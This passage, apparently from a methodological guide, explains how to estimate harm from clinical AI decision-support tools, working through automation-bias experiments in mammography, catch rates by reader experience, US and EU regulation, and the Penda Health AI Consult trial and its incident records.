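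The groups should reflect skill at the task, because users with the same job title can differ widely. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compares early-stage radiology residents with advanced residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Although both groups share the title of resident, misleading AI output nearly halved the early-stage residents' diagnostic accuracy when the patient had cancer, while the advanced residents' accuracy held steady.

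Labels such as "moderately experienced" mean different amounts of experience in different studies. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, the label meant an average of 13 months reading mammograms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, it meant two to three years of neuroradiology. So an evaluator should match users on months of practice or number of cases read.

### A mammography department

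Suppose a department's software suggests the wrong BI-RADS category for 5% of mammograms, or 50 in every 1,000. The percentages in the first row come from Dratsch and colleagues, and the department's mix of readers is invented.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ratings when the suggestion was wrong | 80.2% | 75.2% | 54.5% |
| Wrong ratings after 50 wrong suggestions | 40 | 38 | 27 |
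| Share of the department's readings | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Contribution to the total | 8.0 | 11.3 | 13.6 |

The department can expect about 33 wrong ratings after wrong suggestions per 1,000 mammograms. Using the inexperienced readers' figure for everyone would give 40, and using the veterans' figure for everyone would give 27.

Each group's share has to be its share of the readings, not of the staff. If the department employs two inexperienced, three moderately experienced and five very experienced radiologists, the 20/30/50 mix is right only if they all read the same number of mammograms. If each very experienced radiologist reads twice as many as each of the others, that group does two thirds of the readings, and the estimate falls to 31.

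The percentages also pool suggestions that were too high with suggestions that were too low. Inexperienced readers followed the high ones significantly more than the other groups did. A department whose software mostly raises false alarms would therefore need separate catch rates for the two types of error.

### A range for the 33

In the experiment, the share of correct ratings after wrong suggestions varied among readers, with standard deviations of 14.0, 11.6 and 9.1 percentage points in groups of 11, 11 and 5. Dividing each standard deviation by the square root of its group's size gives a standard error, and combining the standard errors using the department's weights gives a first 95% interval of about 30 to 36.

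That interval is too narrow, because it covers only the choice of radiologists. It treats the 12 wrong suggestions, the error rate and the conditions of the experiment as if they would be the same anywhere. Rough allowances for each, taken one at a time, look like this:

| What might differ | Wrong ratings per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The radiologists who took part | 30 to 36 |
| The 12 wrong suggestions, if the share of readers misled varies from one to the next by a standard deviation of 25 points (assumed) | 25 to 41 |
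| Readers follow wrong advice about half as often | 17 |
| Errors are rarer than in the experiment, which triples the odds of a miss | 42 |
| The software's error rate is between 3% and 8% | 20 to 53 |

The 17 comes from another breast-imaging experiment. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that junior readers made a biased decision in 41.7% of the cases with manipulated advice, compared with 80% wrong ratings among Dratsch's beginners. Some of the gap may come from how wrong answers were counted, because not every wrong rating in Dratsch's experiment matched the suggestion. When the advice came with heat maps, the juniors' figure was 20.0%. The 42 is based on the effect of rare targets in the screening study by Evans and colleagues. That analogy is probably generous, because wrong suggestions were already less common in Dratsch's experiment than cancers were in that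 study's laboratory session.

A fair estimate for this department would be "about 33 per 1,000, plausibly 17 to 42, if 5% of suggestions are wrong". The range should not include uncertainty about the error rate, which is stated separately as a condition. The department can measure the error rate by running the software on a few thousand of its own past mammograms, without involving radiologists in an experiment.

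### How many would have happened without the tool

We can't tell this from Dratsch's experiment, because nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, but we can estimate a rough upper limit. When the suggestions were right, all three groups rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. If they would have done equally well without help on the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, about 20% of those ratings would have been wrong anyway. The wrong suggestions would then account for about 30, 28 and 18 of the wrong ratings in the three groups, or 24 of the department's 33. At the other extreme, if the software failed only on mammograms that the radiologists would also have misread, it would add almost no wrong ratings.

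The aneurysm experiment included readings without AI, so it can show where the answer might lie between these limits. With false marks, inexperienced readers made about twice as many mistakes as on the same scans without the software, so about half of their mistakes were new. A quarter of moderately experienced readers' mistakes were new, and none of very experienced readers' were. If the same proportions applied here, the software would have added about 7 of the 33 misreadings. That estimate is too weak for a risk file because it applies results from three readers per group to a different organ and a different kind of error. Like Guo's pathology results, though, it shows that a tool can add far fewer errors than users act on.

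The same software also raised inexperienced readers' detection rate for real aneurysms from 69% to 100%. A decision about whether to use it has to count the additional aneurysms found as well.

### Why these are misreadings and not injuries

A woman whose mammogram is rated BI-RADS category 1 or 2 returns for her next routine mammogram, so a radiologist who confuses the two makes an error that doesn't affect her care. Category 4 normally leads to a biopsy, so confusing it with category 2 can cause an unnecessary biopsy or leave a cancer untreated.

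Even readers who put a cancer in the wrong category may still choose the right care. In the study of radiology residents, early-stage residents gave the correct category to only 44% of the cancers when the AI was right, but they chose the right management for 92%. In the aneurysm experiment, false marks from the software raised the number of follow-up MRI scans that inexperienced readers recommended from 9 to 21. They recommended a catheter examination of the arteries, which carries more risk, once with the software and once without it. The extra scans cost money and cause worry, but they seldom injure anyone.

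To estimate injuries from the 33 misreadings, the department needs to know what fraction of misreadings changed what happened next and what fraction of those changes caused injury. If the fractions were a third and a tenth, which are invented figures, about one woman per 1,000 would be harmed. A panel of breast specialists could estimate the first fraction from the pairs of categories that readers confused, but estimating the second requires following patients.

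The 33 are only some of the misreadings. Dratsch's readers were also wrong on about a fifth of the mammograms that came with correct suggestions, which would add about 176 wrong ratings per 1,000 with the department's mix. Ordinary screening would produce fewer, because most of its mammograms are plainly normal. The readers would also have made many of these mistakes without any suggestions.

### The safer system can differ by group

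Reweighting can also change which of two products a hospital should buy. In a hypothetical comparison, system A makes 30 subtle errors per 1,000 answers and system B makes 60 obvious ones. Experts follow 60% of subtle errors and 5% of obvious ones. Novices can't tell the two apart and follow 80% of both.

| Errors acted on per 1,000 answers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30 × 0.6 = 18 | 60 × 0.05 = 3 |
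| Novices | 30 × 0.8 = 24 | 60 × 0.8 = 48 |

A's error rate is half of B's. Novices also act on half as many errors with A as with B, but experts act on six times as many. In a hospital with both groups, users act on fewer errors with A if novices receive more than about 38% of the answers, and with B if they receive less.

This comparison assumes that every error users act on is equally dangerous. If a subtle error were twice as likely to cause injury as an obvious one, A would lose its advantage among novices, because its 24 errors would do as much harm as B's 48.

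A developer who tests only with specialists would choose B and might then sell it to patients. The developer could not predict the patients' 48 errors per 1,000 from the specialists' 3.

### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting can adjust only for differences that both the experiment and the hospital have recorded. If the hospital's records show job titles but not time spent reading mammograms, the evaluator can't assign the weights. The result must still lie within the range of the groups, which is 27 to 40 if the department's radiologists resemble Dratsch's. If the evaluator knows that very experienced radiologists do at least half of the readings, the upper end drops to 34.

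Groups of users can also differ in ways unrelated to skill. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a mark from the software, even if they doubted it. Equally experienced radiologists in a country with different liability law might dismiss more false marks, and weighting the estimate by experience would not account for that difference.

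The estimate is harder to apply when people choose when to consult the tool. Dratsch's radiologists saw a suggestion beside every mammogram, whereas a doctor with a chatbot asks when she is unsure. Suppose she catches 80% of wrong answers on easy cases and 20% on hard ones. An experiment with equal numbers of each would put her catch rate at 50%. If nine in ten of her real questions concern hard cases, her catch rate in practice is 26%. Weighting by experience would not correct the 50%, because her experience is the same in both settings. The evaluator could use a log of her questions to weight by difficulty, but only if the experiment also reported catch rates by difficulty.

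Weighting cannot supply data on a group that no experiment included. Simulated users are a poor substitute, since those in Bean's experiment did much better than real people and varied far less.

### Limits for people nobody has studied

For an unstudied group, the evaluator can still calculate what would happen if its members caught every error and if they caught none. Suppose the mammography department plans to let radiographers do 20% of the readings, and no study has tested radiographers with this software. In every 1,000 readings, the radiologists' 80% will include about 26 wrong ratings (0.8 × 33). The radiographers will see 10 wrong suggestions and could follow anywhere from none to all of them, so the total lies between 26 and 36.

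The gap between the limits equals the number of wrong outputs that the unstudied group will see. If radiographers did 80% of the readings, the range would be 7 to 47, which is too wide to use, so the department would need an experiment.

An assumption can narrow the range if there is reason to believe it. If radiographers catch no more errors than the inexperienced radiologists did, the lower limit rises from 26 to 34. But a radiographer with years of training in reading mammograms may well do better than a doctor in her fifth month. The assumption that patients catch no more errors than trainees is plausible for wrong doses, but it fails for errors about the patients' own history, such as a drug they stopped taking last year.

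These limits depend on knowing the error rate. For patients, that rate may be much higher than the published figure, because the models in Bean's experiment failed about six times as often in conversation with the public as they did when given the doctors' full descriptions. The upper limit therefore needs an error rate measured in real conversations with the group in question. The upper limit also doesn't cover correct answers that the group misapplies, which need a separate limit.

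Even wide limits can show which system leads to fewer errors acted on. Suppose experts receive 80% of the answers in the two-system example and unstudied users receive the rest. Users of System A act on at least 0.8 × 18 = 14.4 errors, even if the unstudied users catch every error, while users of System B act on at most 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 60 = 14.4, even if the unstudied users catch none. The two limits are equal when the unstudied share is a fifth, so at any smaller share B leads to fewer errors acted on, however many the unstudied users catch.

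### US rules for professionals and patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software with a medical purpose as a device unless the law exempts it. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026), explains an exemption that Congress created in 2016. The guidance itself is not binding.

According to FDA (2026), software is exempt only if it meets four conditions:

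- It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as test results or treatment guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Software that advises patients or their caregivers fails the third condition and counts as a device. In an FDA example that closely resembles the insulin case, a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from food, blood sugar and planned exercise is a device, partly because its user is not a professional. Software that gives the same written advice to a doctor can be exempt. Mammography software is a device for any user, because it analyzes images.

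FDA doesn't review every medical device before sale. Under separate policies, it chooses not to enforce its requirements for some patient software that it considers low-risk. General chatbots are another gap because the rules depend on the maker's intended use for a product. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, even as consumer tools multiply.

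The rules divide users by license, which is a crude measure of skill at a task. FDA's definition of a professional includes dentists, technologists and clinical social workers as well as physicians. The guidance does recommend that developers name the intended professional user and describe the supporting data in terms that user can understand.

The fourth condition makes an assumption about c, that a professional who can see the reasons for a recommendation will judge it for herself. The evidence for this is mixed. Explanations led medical students in Khanna's study to follow more wrong advice, while radiologists in Spitzer's study did best with step-by-step reasoning. FDA also treats software for urgent decisions as failing the condition, reasoning that automation bias increases when users have no time to consider other information. In Rosbach's experiment, a countdown increased reliance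 only slightly.

The guidance discusses automation bias, including errors of commission and omission, but doesn't call for a catch rate. It says developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to check that they meet the fourth condition. Such a test could establish that doctors can find and understand the basis for a recommendation without measuring how often they notice when a recommendation is wrong.

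FDA may ask for more later. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper would grade risk by how much a function does without supervision and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The discussion paper also acknowledges that benchmarks may miss problems in how people use a product, and lists ways to address this. Several of these would still measure only the output. In a shadow deployment, for example, the software runs alongside normal care without influencing it, so nobody can follow its mistakes. A prospective study could measure c if it recorded what users did with wrong answers.

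### What the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly names automation bias. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, and can disregard or override that output. Article 15 requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act therefore requires a figure related to e, but not a measured catch rate.

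Under the Act, a hospital that uses a high-risk system must assign people with the necessary competence and training to oversee it. A patient who uses one at home has no such protection, because the duties of a "deployer" apply only to those who use AI professionally. The provider must still consider users' expected knowledge and experience when it manages the system's risks.

None of this applies yet to most AI-enabled medical devices. Sánchez reports that a regulation adopted in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements for AI built into products such as medical devices by a year, to August 2, 2028. Sánchez also points out that a clinician can satisfy a requirement for human oversight by countersigning a recommendation without examining it.

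The regulatory documents that a hospital gets from a supplier may state the intended users, the validation results and the declared accuracy, but no catch rate. The hospital can ask the supplier for a catch rate broken down by users' skill and type of error, and for the wrong outputs used to measure it. It can then use those outputs to test a group that the supplier left out.

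## Check the estimate against harm recorded in use

Once people use a tool, an evaluator can compare the harm predicted from experiments with what happens to them. The fullest comparison so far comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial there that recorded an AI tool's advice, clinicians' responses to it and their patients' outcomes.

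### The Penda Health trial

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of these officers to work with a tool called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Between April and July 2025, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. AI Consult sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and shows a green signal for no concerns, yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones. The officer can ignore any signal.

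Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later. A visit counted as a treatment failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients analyzed in the group with the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the group without it. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favors the tool but is not statistically significant.

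### What clinicians did with unsafe alerts

Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 plainly so, or 4.2% in total. A flow diagram in the paper by Agweyu and colleagues traces what the officers did with each kind of alert:

| Panel's judgment of the alert | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
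| Definitely or mostly safe | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| All alerts | 195 (19.5%) | 573 (57.3%) | 232 (23.2%) | 1,000 |

The officers rejected 17 of the 42 unsafe alerts outright, a catch rate of 40%. Counting partly followed alerts as caught raises the rate to 79%. The diagram doesn't show whether officers who partly followed unsafe advice acted on the dangerous portion, so 40% is the more cautious figure. With only 42 alerts, its 95% interval runs from about 27% to 56%. The officers rejected only 22% of the safe alerts, so they could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent.

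The panel found 71.6% of the officers' decisions unjustified, and most of these erred by following the software too little. Of the 716 unjustified decisions, 214 ignored the alert, 487 followed it partly and only 15 followed it fully. Officers fully followed 15 alerts that the panel rated neutral or unsafe. These are probably the same 15 cases, although the diagram doesn't link them.

A review of the tool's earlier version found a similar catch rate. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians examined 1,469 consultations from 2024. The tool made a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 of them (7.8%). Clinicians adopted 25 of these recommendations fully and 42 partly, and did not act on the other 48 (42%).

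The same review reports that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The researchers audited the cases rated as major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician could "adopt" that advice by changing nothing, whereas acting on beneficial advice usually meant revising the plan, so the difference in rates doesn't mean that harmful advice was more persuasive.

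### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

In the trial's raw data, the odds of failure were slightly higher with the tool than without it (an odds ratio of 1.08), but after adjustment they were lower (0.77). The two results probably differ because the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of those in the group without it, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If patients at some clinics tend to do worse whoever treats them, the group with more of those patients starts at a disadvantage.

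An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 45 of 3,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse in the total, because most of its patients went to the clinic with more failures. Adjustment compares patients within the same clinic. In the real trial, the estimates favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. But the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average, so these are not 14 independent confirmations.

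The adjusted result is the better one to use, but it is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. It is also a net figure, so it can't show how many failures the tool itself caused.

### What zero attributed events can rule out

Patients in the trial suffered 33 serious adverse events, made up of 27 hospitalizations and 6 deaths. Independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. To find out how reassuring this is, suppose that the tool seriously harms a share p of patients. The chance of seeing no such harm among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with zero events is the one that makes this chance 5%:

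(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The trial recorded no serious harm from the tool among 4,693 patients, so the statistical *rule of three* gives an upper limit of 3/4,693, or about 0.064% (one patient in about 1,560). The trial is therefore good evidence against a higher rate, but not against a lower one. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so a rate of 0.064% would mean about 256 seriously harmed patients annually. If the tool seriously harmed 100 patients a year, a trial of this size would still have recorded none about 31% of the time.

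The 0.064% limit also holds only if patients are independent and reviewers recognize every harm the tool causes. Patients who see the same officer are not fully independent, and the researchers allowed for this with a factor of 1.5 when they planned the trial. Applying that factor here raises the limit to about 0.10%. If reviewers recognized only half of the harms, the limit would then double to about 0.19%. Harms from errors of omission are the hardest to recognize, because a reviewer has to judge whether an alert that never appeared would have changed the outcome.

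An evaluator can avoid relying on reviewers by comparing all serious events in the two groups, whatever their cause. Fourteen patients had such events in the group with the tool, and 17 did in the other. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, but its confidence interval (0.30 to 1.94) includes almost a doubling of the odds, or about 3.4 extra events per 1,000 patients. This upper limit is about five times the one from the rule of three. The paper's abstract describes the tool as safe, but its discussion includes a warning that the lack of an observed difference is not evidence of equal safety.

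The rule of three can also put an upper limit on s, the chance that an error someone acts on causes injury. In the review of the earlier version, clinicians acted at least partly on 67 harmful recommendations, and Penda's quality team found no resulting adverse outcomes in follow-up records and incident reports. This suggests s was below 3/67, or about 4.5%, less than half the 10% assumed in the first invented example. But if only the 25 fully adopted recommendations exposed patients to the error, the limit rises to 12%, which doesn't rule out 10%. Records also miss patients who got worse and went elsewhere.

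### Why fewer errors did not produce clearly better outcomes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of nearly the same tool, done before the trial, in 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. The paper's two groups, 20,589 and 18,990 visits, add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the first group as 20,859, so the 39,849 total probably comes from two swapped digits. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

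Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians, and 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But when Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

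What the raters counted as an error explains much of this. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians with the tool avoided one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or 7.2 per 100. Since this was a 12.7% reduction, clinicians without the tool must have made a treatment error in about 57% of visits. But only 4.3% of their patients were still unwell. Even if treatment errors caused all of those cases, at most one error in 13 left a patient unwell. If the avoided errors were as harmful as the average error, avoiding them would help at most 0.55 patients per 100 visits.

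The observed difference was 0.5 patients per 100, close to that maximum. But with follow-up answers for only 38.5% of visits, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 or more. The tool could therefore have prevented a worthwhile amount of illness without the study detecting it. The calculation would change if the avoided errors were more dangerous than average, or if they caused harm that takes more than eight days to appear, such as harm from untreated high blood pressure.

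The trial faced the same difficulty. Its designers had planned to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Co-author Bilal Mateen says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Another co-author, Alastair Denniston, points out in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment. A patient with a cold, for example, usually recovers even after a wrong prescription.

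Some of the improvement may also reflect better notes more than better care. The raters saw only the records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. By the end of Korom's study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, and the largest fall in errors, 32%, was in history-taking. In the later trial, the panel also rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the group with the tool, but checks of particular actions, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly or starting treatment for high blood pressure, showed no clear difference. Those checks covered few patients, so they are weak evidence that care stayed the same. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* suggests that unusually high baseline error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the study's result.

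The outcome measures have faults too. In Korom's study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medication sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of patients whose medication was all appropriate. Perhaps the first group was satisfied because they had been given the drug they wanted. An evaluator who used outside visits as a sign of harm would have counted inappropriate prescribing as an improvement.

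The ratings also reveal errors that the tool missed, which the trial's review of red alerts could not detect. Physicians found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the tool's final treatment signal was green, and a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where its final diagnosis signal was green. (These figures include visits in which the software ran silently and clinicians saw no signal.) The raters were strict and often disagreed, so many of these errors may be minor or debatable. But the 4.2% rate of unsafe red alerts can't serve as e for the whole tool, because e must also include errors the tool fails to flag.

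### Other records of harm

Few hospitals will run a trial, so an evaluator will usually have to use records that other people keep for other purposes. Each kind leaves out some of the harm and some of the uses in which no harm occurred:

| Record | Missing from the numerator | Missing from the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Device-incident databases | harm that nobody linked to the software or reported; harm from software outside device rules | how often people used the device, and how often it was wrong |
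| Hospital incident reports | harm that staff did not notice or did not report | wrong outputs that staff caught or that did no harm |
| Published cases | cases that no doctor recognized and wrote up | everyone who received similar advice |
| Surveys | harm to people who don't know the advice was wrong, or who can't or don't answer | how many answers each respondent received and acted on |

The FDA runs MAUDE, the main US database of medical device incidents. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 to devices that use AI. Two product types, a system that identifies bacteria and a home blood-sugar meter, account for 594 of them. (The paper states that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but in its table the four most reported product types account for 82%.) These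 counts are weak evidence of which devices are dangerous, because a manufacturer that reports diligently will look worse than one that doesn't, and nobody knows how many times people used either product.

The reports also lack the details needed to explain an incident. All 943 omit the location, and 32% omit the date. The database classifies two of the events as deaths, but neither report gives a reason to think the device was involved. About 91% are classified as malfunctions, a category that suits a broken sensor better than advice that was wrong for one kind of patient.

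The number of reports can also rise for reasons other than greater danger. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injury in the about three years the system was sold before its maker added AI, and has received at least 100 since. The increase deserves investigation, but without the number of operations before and after the change, nobody can calculate a rate. The system's current owner told Reuters that the reports show only that the device was in use when something went wrong. Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) counts at least 1,401 reports on AI devices between 2021 and October 2025, and notes the FDA's warning that such reports can't establish blame.

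A lack of reports doesn't show that a device is safe. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for only 5.2% of cleared AI devices, a lower share than for comparable devices without AI. The AI devices may be safer, or people may be slower to recognize harm from them. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the plan for a review of regulators' databases, describes concerns that many events remain hidden. Software that regulators don't treat as a device may never appear in these databases. Kenya's regulator, for example, decided that AI Consult was outside its scope.

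Hospitals can investigate incidents more closely. FDA (2026) describes MedSun, a network of more than 300 US clinical facilities that report device problems and work with the agency to understand them. Penda has its own system for any staff member to report harm or a near miss. During Korom's ten-week study, staff filed 12 reports, seven in the group with the tool and five in the other. That is about 3 reports per 10,000 visits, while the physician raters found treatment errors in roughly half of all visits.

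Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool's advice caused harm in none of the 12 cases, but this covers only errors of commission. In three cases, including one in which a woman in early pregnancy received a drug she should not have taken, the tool failed to suggest a safer course. Lyell's students were more careful when they did not expect an alert, but the reports don't show whether the same would have been true of these clinicians.

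In three other cases with the tool, the clinician either didn't see or didn't act on an alert that might have reduced the harm. One of these, the death of an infant with low oxygen levels, happened early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear. In the group without the tool, the software ran silently in the background and produced relevant red alerts in three of the five cases, including another death.

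Published case reports can describe a single event in far more detail, including the conversation with a chatbot if the patient kept it. Suppose the man who injected extra insulin on a chatbot's advice reaches a hospital. His case will appear in a journal only if someone asks what he consulted, connects the advice to his injury and writes it up. An unusual poisoning is more likely to be written up than a common mistake with insulin, so published cases will overrepresent strange errors. Case reports can prove that a kind of harm is possible and show how it happens, but they can't establish how often dangerous answers cause it, because ten cases could come from a thousand such answers or from ten million.

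Surveys can miss harm because they measure only what people noticed. All 36 clinicians with the tool who answered Korom's survey said it improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. Another 21 did not answer, and they may have liked it less. More importantly, a clinician who follows a wrong answer without realizing it will count that visit as a success. Patients are even less able to judge. In the later trial, their satisfaction was the same in both groups, which shows that the tool did not annoy them, but it could still have harmed them without their knowing.

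### Log the errors that users catch

All of these records begin with an injury or a complaint, so they miss the errors that users catch. Without those, a hospital can't calculate a catch rate. An invented log shows what an incident system would overlook:

| Per 1,000 outputs | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 40 |
| Caught by users | 40 | 20 |
| Acted on | 10 | 20 |
| Injuries reported | 0 | 0 |

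Users now act on twice as many of the model's errors as before, because they catch only 50% of them, down from 80%. The incident system shows no change, and a test of the model's accuracy shows an improvement. The hospital can respond before anyone is injured only if it knows about the 40 and the 20.

Users can't report the errors they miss, so a log of their reports would contain mostly caught errors and make the catch rate look close to 100%. Penda's clinicians could give each of the tool's responses a thumbs up or down, but they rated only 12.5%, and 94.5% of those ratings were positive. Independent reviewers also need to check a random sample of outputs, as the trial's panel did with red alerts, and the sample should include cases in which the tool raised no concern. The log should keep the user's draft from before the advice, the advice itself and the final decision for each case, so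 that reviewers can tell whether the tool introduced an error or failed to correct one.

A hospital that logs caught errors separately also avoids discouraging clinicians from catching them. In Korom's study, Penda tracked how often clinicians ended a visit with a red alert unresolved and showed each clinician how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell from 35–40% to 20%. Most of that drop was probably good for patients, since most alerts are sound. But the measure counts every ignored alert as a failure. A clinician who rightly rejected one of the trial's 17 unsafe alerts would have ranked lower for it, so clinicians who wanted a better score had a reason to follow even unsafe alerts.

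A log like this also makes injuries easier to measure, because the hospital can follow up only the patients whose clinicians acted on a wrong output. If 300 such patients came to no harm, the rule of three would put s below 1% for that mix of errors. In the trial, officers acted at least partly on 25 unsafe alerts per 1,000, so finding 300 would mean reviewing about 12,000 red alerts. That is a large task for a single clinic but feasible for a hospital network or a supplier. The same review would also measure the error rate and catch rate for those alerts.
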